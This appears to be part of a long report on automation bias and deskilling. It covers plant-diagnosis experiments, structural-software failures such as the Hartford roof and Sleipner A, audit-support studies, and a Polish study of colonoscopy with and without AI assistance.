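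The 2008 study suggests that such an error comes from a habit of incomplete checking. During the first nine faults, when the aid was always right, the people who later accepted its wrong diagnosis opened about half of the relevant readings, while those who later rejected it opened 89 per cent. An employer who could see how reviewers check correct results might therefore identify those at risk before they make a mistake.

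Telling people to check is not enough, since the researchers had told all of these participants to do so. Letting them see the aid fail works better. In the second experiment of 2012, people who had been given a wrong diagnosis at the start later took 97.4 per cent of the necessary steps, compared with 92.0 per cent for people who had not. As the table shows, they also accepted the final wrong diagnosis much less often. Their trust in the aid, rated on a ten-point scale, fell sharply after the early failure and recovered slowly as the aid got more faults right, but they did not check less as their trust returned.

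This seems to conflict with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias and that experts show it too. The two findings are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate", because 2 of the 44 people with an earlier failure still accepted the wrong diagnosis. A fall in such errors from about 20 per cent to 5 per cent would still be well worthwhile for an employer, although these figures rest on a total of only 11 errors.

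The kind of failure people experience in training also matters. In the 2008 study, half the participants saw the aid miss two of ten faults in training, while the others saw it catch them all. When the aid first failed to raise an alarm after training, 18 per cent of those who had seen it miss faults overlooked the problem, compared with 80 per cent of those who had not. But the two groups were about equally likely to accept the wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which participants who met wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the plant more closely when the aid raised no alarm.

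People evidently learn which function of an aid to distrust and keep trusting the rest. An engineer who has seen an analysis program crash many times may be no more suspicious of the stresses it calculates when it runs smoothly. Training for such a program should include cases where its results are plausible but wrong.

Onnasch and Wickens (2013), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, attribute over-reliance partly to a long run of correct advice before the first failure. The second experiment of 2012 compared runs of 5 and 20 correct diagnoses and found no significant difference. Among people who had not met an earlier failure, 6 of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after the short run and 3 of 22 after the long one. Five correct diagnoses can therefore be enough for some people to accept a wrong one, but the longest run lasted only two hours, so the result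 is weak evidence about an aid that has been right for years.

People also checked less thoroughly when checking took more effort. In the first experiment, they took 97.6 per cent of the necessary steps when only two readings were needed, and 91.1 per cent when the steps included trial interventions. Designers can therefore supplement training by placing the few readings that would expose an error next to the recommendation.

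### Looking without weighing

Many of those who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to check it (11 of 18 in the first 2012 experiment and 5 of 11 in the second), and those readings unambiguously contradicted the aid. In the first experiment, people who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they did when the aid was right, while people who missed it did not.

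In the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues stopped each person as soon as they had decided whether to accept the final diagnosis, and asked what the readings had been. Of the five who had looked at everything and still accepted the diagnosis, four could not report the readings correctly. Three of those four said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, when it was actually much lower. The fifth reported the readings correctly but could give no clear reason for having followed the aid. Of the 77 people who rejected the diagnosis, only 4 could not recall everything they had checked.

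Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". There were so few people, and they were questioned only after deciding, so some of them may instead have seen the low flow and then misremembered it to fit their choice. Either way, a form that asks a reviewer to tick off each item would not have helped, because these people could honestly have ticked every box.

A better form would ask the reviewer to write down what a reading should be if the advice is right before opening it, and what it actually is afterwards. Someone who writes "normal" and then a much lower number is more likely to notice the conflict. None of the Berlin experiments tested this. People could also reach their own answer before seeing the aid's, so that they already know what the readings mean.

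### Lacking the knowledge to judge

A person can also open every reading, think hard about each and still accept wrong advice because they don't know enough to see that it is wrong. The Berlin researchers largely excluded this cause by training people on every fault and testing them. It is a serious possibility in well-test interpretation, because choosing the model is beyond many of the engineers who have to do it. If Will's novices accepted a bad model because they did not know how a reservoir can affect the pressure, reminding them to look more carefully would have helped little.

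Practice with a failing aid could even make such people's decisions worse. It would teach them that the advice is sometimes wrong but not how to recognise when, so they might also reject more of the right advice. They need instruction in the subject, with worked cases and known answers. Until they have had it, someone else should check the advice.

An office could use the Berlin method to find out which remedy it needs. It would plant a wrong result in a training exercise, record which figures the reviewer opens, and afterwards ask the reviewer what those figures showed. Anyone who accepted the result would then get a similar problem to solve without the aid. A reviewer who solves it had the necessary knowledge but did not use it, while one who fails may never have been able to check the advice.

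## Structural analysis software: collapses, near misses and the hand check

Structural analysis software calculates the forces, stresses and movements in a structure from an engineer's description of the structure, its supports and its loads. SACON recommended how to set up such a calculation, whereas analysis software only carries out the one the engineer has set up. It is just as hard to check as SACON, because it contains knowledge that its user may lack. Gardner observes in *Automation of the design process* that software now contains much of the detailed knowledge of engineering, though not the judgement, so an operator can obtain a solution without understanding how it was produced. When engineers accept a wrong result, the program has usually computed it correctly from an unsuitable model.

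The evidence on structural analysis software comes from investigations carried out after something went wrong, beginning with a roof in Connecticut, because nobody plants errors in real buildings as the Berlin researchers did in their simulated plant.

### The Hartford arena roof

At 4:19 a.m. on 18 January 1978, after heavy snow, the roof of the Hartford Civic Center fell 25 metres to the floor of the empty arena. About 5,000 people had watched a basketball game there the evening before. The roof was a space frame, a three-dimensional lattice of steel bars, measuring 91 by 110 metres and standing on four legs. Its designers had chosen an unusual layout to save money and used computer analysis to verify that it was safe. According to an article by the forensic engineer Sean Brady in Engineers Ireland, they had persuaded the city to buy the program by citing half a million dollars of savings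 in construction.

The bars in the top layer were in compression, and a slender bar in compression can buckle, bowing sideways and giving way. The buckling load is inversely proportional to the square of the length over which the bar is free to bow. The designers assumed that diagonal members held each top bar at its midpoint, leaving a free length of 4.57 metres. But along the edges of the roof, the diagonals lay in the same sloping plane as the bar and could hold it only within that plane. In the other direction, the bar was free to bow over its full 9.14 metres, so it would buckle at about a quarter of the load.

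Martin and Delatte (2001), in *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse*, draw on the report of Lev Zetlin Associates, which investigated the collapse for the city. The designers' computer model included only the main bars and main diagonals, not the intermediate members. It applied the roof loads only at the main joints, although some posts stood on the middle of a bar and bent it. Zetlin's engineers concluded that a model with these members and loads would have revealed the instability. They found the outer top bars overloaded by 852 per cent on the east and west sides and by 213 per cent on the north and south, and the inner top bars running east to west overloaded by 72 per cent.

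An overload of 852 per cent means that a bar had to carry about nine and a half times its capacity. The missing brace cannot explain all of this, since a fourfold loss of strength would overload an otherwise adequate bar by 300 per cent at most. Bending, flexible joints and a frame 28 per cent heavier than the designers had estimated added to the overload. Buckled bars pass load to their neighbours, which is probably how the roof lasted five years. On the night it fell, it was carrying about half the load it should have been able to bear.

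Not everyone accepted Zetlin's account. A second firm thought that the bars had failed by twisting, though it agreed that gross design errors were responsible. A consultant working for the architect's insurer blamed a weld at the scoreboard, and the designers disputed Zetlin's findings. The parties settled out of court, so no judge decided between these explanations. But the frame had shown signs of trouble long before the snow came:

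1. While it was still on the ground, the inspection agency told the engineers that some joints were sagging too much. Nobody acted.
2. Once jacks had raised the frame onto its legs, it sagged twice as far as the program had predicted. The engineers replied that such differences between theory and reality were to be expected.
3. The subcontractor fitting panels around the edge found the frame too distorted for his supports. The project manager told him to deal with it or be responsible for the delay, so he cut some supports and remade others.
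4. In 1974, the year after the roof was finished, a citizen told the engineers that the visible sag looked unsafe. They and the contractor assured the city that all was well.

The engineers' reply to the second warning was partly right, because no model matches a structure exactly. But an elastic frame sags in proportion to its load, so even if the frame was 28 per cent too heavy from the start, it should have sagged only about 28 per cent more than predicted. The frame must have been much less stiff than the model to account for the rest of the difference. An engineer could have seen that something was wrong without special knowledge of buckling.

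These engineers had the contrary evidence and explained it away, like the participants in Berlin who opened the right readings and still followed the aid. Brady suggests that the designers had argued that they needed the program, and so could not doubt its results without doubting the purchase. That is conjecture about their motives, but it fits their answers. There was also no independent engineer to press the point, because the construction manager had refused to hire a structural engineer to inspect the work, calling it a waste of money, and the city did not require the peer review it usually demanded for projects of this size.

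### Sleipner A

The concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform was 110 metres high and had 24 cells, four of which continued upwards as shafts to carry the deck. Where the cells met, their walls enclosed small triangular spaces called tricells. These were open at the top and filled with seawater, so their walls had to resist high water pressure. On 23 August 1991, contractors were lowering the base into a Norwegian fjord to prepare for fitting the deck when a tricell wall failed. The structure sank within 18 minutes. *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (Draugen Industriminne, 2018) recounts that all 22 people on board escaped. The total loss was about 700 million dollars.

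The designers had divided the base into 23,000 finite elements. Where the wall failed, the analysis gave shear forces that were only 53 per cent of the correct values, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991), which reported the findings of the platform's operator. (Shear is the force that tends to slide one slice of a wall past the next.)

*The Sleipner Incident* (2016), from the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, reconstructs the error with a simplified model of one tricell. Computers at the time could model the whole base only with large elements, and those near the tricells were distorted. The reconstruction takes the stress at a single point in the middle of each element. In a rectangular element, this stress happens to equal the average shear stress across the wall at that point, and two such values give the exact shear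 force at the end of the wall, even with a coarse mesh. The same method was wrong by about 48 per cent with distorted elements like the designers'.

A hand calculation avoids the mesh by treating a strip of the wall one metre high as a beam 5 metres long, with water pressing evenly along it. By symmetry, each end carries half the load, so the shear force there is the pressure times 2.5 metres. Under 67 metres of water the pressure is about 670 kilonewtons per square metre, which gives nearly 1,700 kilonewtons, the weight of about 170 tonnes. An engineer who compared this with the program's figure would have found that the two differed by nearly a factor of two.

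Two accounts suggest that the calculation would also have shown that the wall was too weak. Iain MacLeod, in *Time to reflect*, did it for the same depth of water and found the shear to be three times the allowable value. Borthwick, Carpenter and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of understanding computer analyses in civil engineering*, likewise write that a few lines on the back of an envelope would have exposed the lack of reinforcement. But even the program's wrong result, taken as 53 per cent of MacLeod's figure, is about 1.6 times his allowable value and should have failed the wall by his standard. The designers must therefore have been using a more generous estimate of its strength.

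*Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) explains that the 1977 Norwegian concrete code greatly overestimated how much compression along the wall would help it resist shear. The code's rules predicted failure under 120 metres of water, but the wall failed at about 65. With the required safety factor, the wall had to hold to 105 metres, so an engineer who had the right force and trusted the code might still have passed it. Statoil also concluded that correct forces alone would not have produced a correct design, because the joint needed its own detailed analysis. The hand calculation would have exposed the error in the computer analysis, and it might have led someone to examine the joint more closely.

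The engineers had a procedure for hand checks, but they relied on the software to identify the critical places to check. Because the software underestimated the force and overestimated the strength, it did not identify the ends of the tricell walls. An aid that flags its own doubtful cases can fail in the same way. The project's expensive formal quality assurance also missed the mistake.

On the day of the sinking, the contractor told Shell that the tricells were probably too weak. The same consultant had made the same error on Shell's Draugen platform, which was then under construction. Shell stopped work on that base and commissioned in-house and outside analyses. After about three months, the analyses agreed with the contractor's tests on full-scale models, and work resumed. Shell's manager for the base said that from then on they had to test every important conclusion with independent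 experts.

The designers of Sleipner's replacement returned to the hand methods used for the first such platforms 20 years earlier. They expected the faults in the software to take a long time to find, and the lost gas production was worth perhaps a million dollars a day. By the time new computer results arrived, they had designed the whole base by hand and most of it was built.

### Smaller errors reported to CROSS

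Most modelling errors do not cause a collapse. Professionals report some of these errors to CROSS (Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures), a British scheme that receives safety concerns in confidence and publishes them anonymously. Livesey (2025), in *What we're learning from CROSS*, counts more than 1,000 reports published over twenty years, including several recent ones about computer modelling.

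One of these, CROSS's *Unconservative design of flat slab due to software modelling issues* (2024), reprints a case that had already appeared by 2020. The upper walls of a large house did not line up with those below, so a concrete slab had to carry them. To save time, the designers modelled a blockwork wall as a thin concrete one. According to Building Engineer's *Cross Report*, when they exported the slab to a second program, the wall became a line of equivalent stiffness and acted as a very stiff beam as deep as the wall was high. In the model, this beam held up the slab, which real blockwork cannot do, so the slab seemed to need little reinforcement.

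The builders gave the slab about half the reinforcement it needed. The error was discovered when the wall above cracked badly, and the owner then needed temporary props and a heavy steel beam. According to Livesey, nobody had checked the modelling or compared the results with a hand calculation. There had been no independent review, and nobody experienced had looked over the final drawings. CROSS's expert panel added that a quick look at the wall stresses already in the model would have shown values unsuitable for masonry.

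CROSS's *Risks associated with using outdated design software* (2025) reports a concern that such software may be leading to incorrect and potentially unsafe results. An old version of a program may, for example, apply design rules that have since changed, or contain a fault that its maker has since corrected. The person who raised the concern did so without waiting for a structure to show damage. CROSS's *Incorrect steel section properties in structural analysis software* (2026) describes how a reporter found wrong data for a steel section in a program's database. Such a mistake can affect every design that uses the section, however carefully the engineer builds the model.

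Other people's checks exposed several earlier errors. ICE's *20 safety lessons from 20 years of CROSS-UK* (2026) recalls a building control officer who noticed a recurring mistake in calculations that turned out to come from a flaw in the design software. In Building Engineer's *Concern over construction sequence of concrete frame*, a firm reviewing another's design found that the design did not properly allow for the order in which the frame would be built. Building Engineer's *CROSS UK Report 1301* describes peer reviewers who found engineers copying forces from a finite-element model into spreadsheets meant only for evenly loaded slabs. Both tools may have worked as intended, but the engineers combined them wrongly.

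### What the cases can prove

All this is good evidence that engineers sometimes trust results they have not checked, but it does not show how often. CROSS hears about errors that somebody noticed and chose to report, and a designer who corrects a model before anyone else sees it has little reason to report the error. Nobody has counted the mistakes that software prevented either, though Gardner thinks it has virtually eliminated arithmetic errors.

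The cases also lack a comparison group of engineers working without software, and older failures suggest that such a group would have made similar mistakes. MacLeod lists the root causes of seven major failures, from the Tay Bridge in 1879 to Sleipner. In each, the engineers had left something out or assumed something false, such as too little wind on the Tay Bridge, and none was caused by an error in doing the calculations. Brady cites the Quebec Bridge as an even closer parallel to Hartford. Its designers, working without computers in the early twentieth century, went on trusting their analysis while the half-built bridge showed clear signs of distress, and 75 workers died when it fell.

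No one measured skill, either. The Hartford designers had only just acquired their program, so their abilities cannot have declined through years of using it. At Sleipner, the contractor suspected the tricells within hours, and engineers then designed a replacement by hand. Someone involved evidently still had the necessary knowledge, though perhaps not the people who ran the original analysis. Those hand methods were two decades old, which recalls Bainbridge's worry that an automated system may depend on skills people learned before it existed. A firm whose staff had all started with software might have found the replacement much harder to design.

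Some CROSS reporters blame a lack of skill. One, in Building Engineer's *Structural engineer alerts authority to inadequate steel beam designs*, attributes bad designs for house extensions to unqualified people who buy a program and submit its calculations after little training. These users never had the skill and might not have attempted the work without the program. This is a failure to control who designs beams, rather than a case of trained engineers losing skill or never acquiring it. To show that software reduces skill, researchers would have to test engineers without it, either comparing similar engineers with different histories of using it or retesting the same engineers over several years.

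### Cooley's argument and the reply

Mike Cooley, an Irish design engineer and trade unionist who worked at Lucas Aerospace in Britain, argued in *Architect or Bee?* (1980) that computer-aided design deskills engineers. He compared it with Frederick Taylor's scientific management, which divided manual work into small, timed tasks and left the planning to managers. Cooley thought the computer let employers do the same to intellectual work, by putting part of the designer's knowledge into a program and dividing the rest into narrow tasks performed at the machine's pace. A designer who handles only fragments, he argued, loses sight of the whole product and loses the practical judgement that comes from seeing a design through to a finished object. He wanted to keep the computer but have engineers help design systems that would draw on their skill and extend it.

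Cooley's argument goes further than Bainbridge's because he was also concerned with who controls the work. An employer could in principle remedy fading skills with practice, such as a weekly exercise in hand calculation, but that would not change who has control.

His claim about fragmentation has held up less well than his claim about skill. Gardner describes programs that pass data from analysis to drawing to scheduling, so that one operator can go from the initial data to output ready for manufacture. Such programs combine tasks, although the operator may understand less of each one. Work at Hartford was fragmented, with five subcontracts and confusion over who was responsible for the whole project, but the program did not cause this.

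Gardner largely agrees with Cooley about skill. Engineers used to acquire a "feel" for a sensible answer by working through calculations, and younger ones now have little need to do so. Yet software makes more complex structures possible, and engineers need more of this feel to notice wrong results in them. Brady adds that firms could have spent the time they use for software training on teaching engineers first principles.

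MacLeod accepts that deskilling is a hazard but thinks software can also remedy it: "Computer use is seen as the problem; in reality it is the solution." For example, an engineer used to frames with diagonal bracing might analyse one without it and see it bend sideways into an unfamiliar shape. Suspecting an error, she might vary the stiffness of the members and discover that the two kinds of frame resist wind in fundamentally different ways. Each variation might have taken her hours by hand.

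In the Sleipner investigation, Collins and Vecchio's group in Toronto modelled the failed wall with software built on years of experiments. It predicted failure under 62 metres of water, close to the actual 65. The platform's designers then asked what would have happened with different reinforcement. After 14 analyses, the group told them that either of two modest changes would have let the tricell withstand about 20 metres more water. The designers could have continued the stirrups (steel links) higher up the wall or lengthened certain bars by half a metre.

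But MacLeod's engineer learned from the shape because it surprised her, and it surprised her because she already knew how braced frames behave. A graduate without that knowledge might have accepted the picture. Gardner calls it naive to think that computers give designers more time to think, since a firm will treat the time saved as an efficiency gain. MacLeod answers that engineers on unfamiliar projects must not skip this reflection. That is a good reason to make time for it, but it doesn't show that firms do.

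Exploring more designs can even leave less room for error. Martin and Delatte quote the engineer Henry Petroski, who warned that designers using computers are tempted to make every part as light as the rules permit, while those working by hand tended to leave some extra strength. Sleipner's outer walls were 490 millimetres thick, where an older designer might have rounded up to 500. Weight mattered more there than in most structures, because the base would not have floated if its walls were too thick. Even so, a design with less spare strength depends more on the analysis being right.

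### Which check catches which error

The simplest safeguard is a rough hand calculation. It works best where equilibrium alone determines the answer, as with the shear in the tricell wall. Other quantities also depend on the relative stiffness of the parts, and a hand calculation can only approximate them. In NAFEMS's reconstruction, the hand calculation overestimated the bending by about 14 per cent, which is on the safe side, and underestimated the force along the wall by about 10 per cent. Neither error would hide a discrepancy of a factor of two. Engineers who do the calculation also get some of the practice they lose by using the program.

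Borthwick and colleagues recommend doing the initial design and checks before building the sophisticated model, because an engineer who already expects 1,700 kilonewtons will find it harder to overlook a result of 900. A simple model can also be safer. The reporter in Building Engineer's *Further example of incorrect finite element modelling* suggests that designers who are unsure how masonry walls will interact with the rest of the model should enter them only as loads. In the model of the large house, the slab would then have had to carry its wall without help from a beam that did not exist.

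Another engineer can build an independent model, as Shell's analysts did for Draugen. This can catch a poor mesh or a bad modelling choice if the second engineer starts from the drawings and makes those choices independently. But two models built in the same program would both use the wrong steel data, and two engineers who both believed the Hartford bars were braced would get the same wrong answer.

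MacLeod uses reflective questions to find what a model leaves out. He would have had Sleipner's designers ask whether their model was more complex than it needed to be, whether the mesh was adequate, and whether they could do a simple check. He distinguishes validation (is this model capable of meeting the requirements?) from verification (has the engineer implemented it correctly?). In the 1960s, many British designers of tower blocks made from factory-built panels followed a code written mainly for concrete frames cast on site. The code did not cover the connections between panels, and the designers did not ask whether it did. One block, Ronan Point, partly collapsed in 1968, killing four people. Verification would not have helped, because a designer could have applied the code perfectly and still missed this gap.

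However, a question can only prompt someone to look. If anyone had asked the Hartford designers whether the top bars were braced, they would probably have said yes and pointed to the diagonals.

| Safeguard | Can catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rough hand calculation | Forces or reinforcement far from the right value (Sleipner, the flat slab) | A false assumption that the engineer repeats by hand (Hartford's bracing) |
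| Simple model first | The same errors, and unexpected effects of added complexity | Problems in a local detail, such as the tricell joint |
| Independent model | Poor meshes and modelling choices; wrong section data, if the second program has its own database | Errors in shared drawings, design codes or assumptions |
| Reflective questions | Omissions, such as buckling or connections that a code does not cover | Anything the person answering does not know |
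| Comparison with the real structure | Any error that visibly changes how the structure behaves | Weaknesses that give no sign before failure |

Software makers can automate some of this. Ivar (1997), in *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident*, called for commercial programs to warn users when there is a risk of error, and MacLeod thinks that a built-in rule could have flagged the Sleipner fault. A warning about badly shaped elements would be useful and easy to add. But such rules can only cover mistakes that the programmers have foreseen, and they would not detect that the braces on a drawing lie in the wrong plane.

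These safeguards would have helped little at Hartford unless someone had been required to act on the results. Borthwick and colleagues propose gateway checks, which stop an analysis or design from going further until it meets set criteria. Similar checks could be used on site. If the contract had forbidden anyone to load the frame until an engineer had accounted for its deflection, the claim that "such differences are to be expected" would have needed a calculation to support it.

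## Auditors and endoscopists after the aid is taken away

People's results with an aid are weak evidence of how well they would do without it. For example, an engineer might once have chosen the right analysis for 80 brackets in 100 on her own but now manage only 40. If her aid is right 95 times in 100 and she always follows it, she will get 95 right both before and after her decline, so only a test without the aid would show it.

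A single low score without the aid does not prove deskilling, since the person tested may never have had the skill. Researchers need a comparison, but if they retest the same people over time, other things will have changed too, and if they compare people who have worked with different aids, those people may have differed from the start. Randomly assigning the aid is more reliable but rarely practical over years. Performance on any such test also depends on effort as well as skill. Someone used to help may look less carefully on a day without it, which a warning might correct at once, while a lost skill takes practice to restore.

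The Berlin researchers took their aid away for the last 40 minutes and found no loss of diagnostic skill, but their participants had used it for only two hours. The best evidence on longer use comes from auditing and medicine. Large audit firms do similar work with different software, so researchers can compare their auditors. Endoscopists, who examine the inside of the bowel with a camera, repeat one procedure thousands of times, and a laboratory can confirm what they find. Engineering jobs vary more, and an office has little reason to withdraw a working program to test its staff.

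### The theory of technology dominance

Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton, who study accounting systems, proposed a theory in 1998 that predicts such losses. They wanted to explain why the big professional firms had almost completely abandoned expert systems a decade after promoting them as a way to cut labour costs and share expertise. *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) develops the theory and lists engineering among the professions concerned.

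Four of its eight propositions predict when people will rely on an aid, meaning that they take its output into account when they decide. They predict that beginners will rely on it most, and less as they gain experience. Experienced people will rely on it mainly when the task is complex, they know the aid well, and it seems to reason as an expert would.

The theory then predicts that reliance will lead to poor decisions when an aid holds expert knowledge and its user is a novice. The novice has to gather and interpret the facts that the aid needs, may make mistakes in doing so, and then knows too little to judge whether the aid's answer is reasonable. An engineer who wrongly told SACON that heating did not matter, and then saw nothing odd in the strategy it recommended, would have failed in both ways. If the user is also an expert, the theory predicts better decisions, because the user and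 the aid can correct each other as two colleagues would.

Some experiments support the prediction about novices. Sutton and colleagues describe one by Seow (2011) in which people looked for weaknesses in a company's internal controls. Novices whose software led them through a fixed set of controls missed more of the weaknesses outside that set than novices who had to explore for themselves.

The prediction about experts has less support. In an experiment by Jensen and colleagues (2010), students and law-enforcement officers used an aid to judge whether people in recorded interviews were lying. The students relied on it more, as the theory predicts, but the officers benefited no more than the students did. Officers often disregarded the aid's recommendations, and in many cases they did not open the explanation when a recommendation contradicted their judgment. Sutton and colleagues see this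 as a reason to think harder about the explanations that aids provide. It also limits what the theory can predict about deskilling, because a professional who ignores an aid keeps practising, but also rejects some correct advice.

The last two propositions concern the long run. Continued use of an aid is supposed to deskill people, by which Arnold and Sutton mean both that experts lose a skill and that novices never acquire it. On their account, an expert has stored many patterns linking a problem's features to a solution. Someone who only enters data and reads off a recommendation has little reason to form such patterns, and an expert who stops recalling them will gradually lose them. The extended theory adds that experts who can choose when to take part will do so less and less, until they are as vulnerable as novices.

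The other long-run prediction is that a profession's knowledge will stop growing. If few practitioners can do the work unaided, few can argue about how to do it better, while the aid keeps applying the old methods. For example, the Norwegian concrete code of 1977 overestimated the strength of walls like Sleipner's. Such an error could survive longer if designers knew the code only as something a program applied. Sutton and colleagues admit that this prediction is very hard to test, because it is unclear how anyone would recognise stagnation. They also accept that building such systems may produce new knowledge.

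The extended theory's account of novices relies on weak evidence. It draws on the "Google effect", a 2011 finding that people remember information less well if they expect to be able to look it up. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, note that parts of this finding have repeatedly failed to replicate. They also cite reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' skills. But a student with a calculator still decides what to calculate, whereas an aid like SACON makes some of those decisions. Margondai and colleagues draw a similar line between older tools, which took over storage and arithmetic, and generative AI, which can compose the answer.

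### Auditors from different firms

Auditors check a company's accounts, and early in the work they have to consider what could go wrong in a business of that kind. Some firms' software leaves this largely to the auditor, while other firms' software supplies a good deal of guidance. Dowling, Leech and Moroney (2008), in *Audit Support System Design and the Declarative Knowledge of Long-Term Users*, asked auditors from three major international firms to list the main business risks in an industry they knew, without their firm's system. Those who normally worked with little decision support listed more of the relevant risks. The auditors had about six years' experience on average, according to Arnold, Collier and colleagues (2018), in *Can Knowledge-Based Systems Be Designed to Counteract Deskilling Effects?*

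Listing risks from memory is a reasonable test even for auditors who see the list on screen every day, because they need to know the subject independently to notice what the list omits. MacLeod's reflective questions for structural designers depend on the same kind of knowledge.

A more serious difficulty is that the firms differed in more than their software. Dowling and Leech (2007), in *Audit support systems and decision aids*, had examined the systems of five international firms. Their measure of how restrictive a system was combined the software's limits with the structure the firm imposed on the audit. A firm with restrictive software may therefore also prescribe more of the work in its manuals, and may recruit and train people differently. With only three firms, no analysis can separate these influences, and Dowling and the other researchers rightly called their evidence preliminary.

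Stuart and Prawitt (2012) compared auditors from two firms, one of which prescribed its procedures closely while the other left more to individual judgement. Arnold and colleagues report that the two groups did equally well on two simple tasks, but that auditors from the more formal firm did significantly worse on two complex ones. An employer who tested staff only on routine work would therefore have seen no difference. The equal scores on the simple tasks make it less likely that the more formal firm just had weaker staff, unless the tasks were so easy that anyone would have passed. Arnold and colleagues present the result as evidence about software, although the firms differed in formality in general.

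Neither study shows that anyone lost a skill. Audit support systems had been in use for over a decade by 2008, so auditors with six years' experience had probably worked with one from the start. If the software was responsible, these auditors more likely never acquired the skill than lost it.

McCall, Arnold and Sutton (2008), in *Use of knowledge management systems*, ran a learning experiment instead of comparing firms. One group of management accountants learned with a computer system that gave easy access to the relevant information, and another group searched through printed materials. The group with the system did better on projects along the way. But when the researchers tested everyone without any materials after several weeks, that group remembered significantly less and performed worse.

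This is the best evidence of the three that an aid can cause the difference, though it covers learners over a few weeks rather than professionals over years. Arnold and Sutton were also testing their own theory, so a replication by other researchers would be useful. The result doesn't mean that all such systems teach badly, since Arnold and colleagues later improved what novices learned by redesigning one, INSOLVE.

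Interviews with auditors broadly agree with these tests but are weaker evidence. Axelsen (2012), in *Continued use of intelligent decision aids and auditor knowledge*, linked poorer knowledge to using an aid for longer, depending on it more, and having it do more of the routine work. Sutton and colleagues mention novices at one firm who thought they were better auditors than their predecessors because the software made their tasks easy, and junior auditors in another study who admitted that they did not really know what they were doing. They treat both the confidence and the admission as support for the theory, so it is hard to see what a novice could have said that would count against it.

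Audit firms are aware of the danger. For their 2025 paper *AI Use in Auditing*, Seethamraju and Hecimovic interviewed 14 people, nearly all from audit firms. They found that the firms confined AI tools to narrow tasks and trained junior staff alongside the tools. Use was generally optional, though audit managers who did not use a tool had to explain why. The interviewees believed that auditors would keep making the judgements themselves. They may be right, but finding out would require testing auditors without the tools.

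### An accounting firm without its system

To observe deskilling in the strict sense, researchers need people who once did the work themselves. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found such people in an accounting firm and published the case in several versions between 2018 and 2023. According to Sutton and colleagues, who describe the early versions, an advanced system took over certain tax planning and compliance tasks from the staff. After a few years the firm discontinued the system and gave the tasks back to the same people, who could no longer perform them competently. Sutton and colleagues judged that the staff retained the knowledge of advanced novices.

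Nobody had measured the staff's ability before the system arrived, and tax rules and procedures may have changed over several years, so some of what looked like forgetting may have been a failure to keep up. Either way, the organisation had nobody who could do the work properly. Seethamraju and Hecimovic cite the 2023 version for the claim that this kind of automation can weaken people's awareness of an activity as well as their competence. That would help explain why the organisation learned of the problem only after giving up the system.

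The designers of Sleipner's replacement did better when they returned to hand methods, perhaps because enough of them remembered how. But engineers also have an advantage over tax staff, because they can work out the shear in a wall again from equilibrium, while tax staff cannot derive a forgotten rule. An engineering office might therefore recover faster from losing a program, provided its staff once learned the principles properly. It could test this at little expense by redoing one finished job by hand before it has to work without the program.

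### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI systems now help by marking suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

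Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, drew on a trial at four Polish centres. The centres installed an AI system in late 2021, and it was then on or off depending on the date. This let the researchers compare ordinary examinations from the three months before its arrival with examinations on AI-free days in the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations after the change. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

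| Examinations without AI | Before (795) | After (648) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 0.009 |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 | 0.92 |
| Found cancer | 0.8% | 1.2% | 0.35 |

The detection rate fell by six percentage points, or about a fifth (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). If the fall was real and the AI caused it, a few months of using the AI part of the time made very experienced doctors markedly worse at detection when they worked without it.

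Critics, whose points Margondai and colleagues collect, doubt this for several reasons. One is that the secondary outcomes, adenomas per examination and advanced adenomas, did not fall significantly, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it looks, because adenomas per examination fell by a fifth, as the detection rate did, and the result only narrowly missed significance. The number of advanced adenomas held steady, so the doctors may have been missing mainly the less dangerous growths. But advanced adenomas were so rare that the data are compatible with a fall of nearly half.

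The objection about patients is stronger. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which lowers detection, and more of them were men, which raises it. Adjusting for age and sex left the result almost unchanged. However, Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 diagnostic examinations in the later period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. The additional patients may have differed in ways that age and sex do not capture, and over a third of all patients had no recorded reason for the examination.

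Detection was 25.3 per cent on days when the AI was on, higher than the 22.4 per cent on AI-free days but below the 28.4 per cent from before the system arrived. Budzyń and colleagues infer that some trials have made AI look more helpful than it is by comparing it with doctors whom it had already made worse. But if the later patients had fewer adenomas, detection would also have been lower on both kinds of day.

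The study also included only 19 doctors. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the 14 men's fell only from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, a drop that could easily be chance. A conclusion about experienced doctors in general therefore depends heavily on five people who began with unusually high rates. Very high rates over a short period are often partly luck and tend to fall afterwards, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge when discussing the centres with the highest initial rates.

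Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. To rule out other changes over time, Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. The same argument makes rapid deskilling unlikely. Their explanation is that people who are used to support become less motivated and focused without it. Records of how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel would have helped to test this, but the researchers had none.

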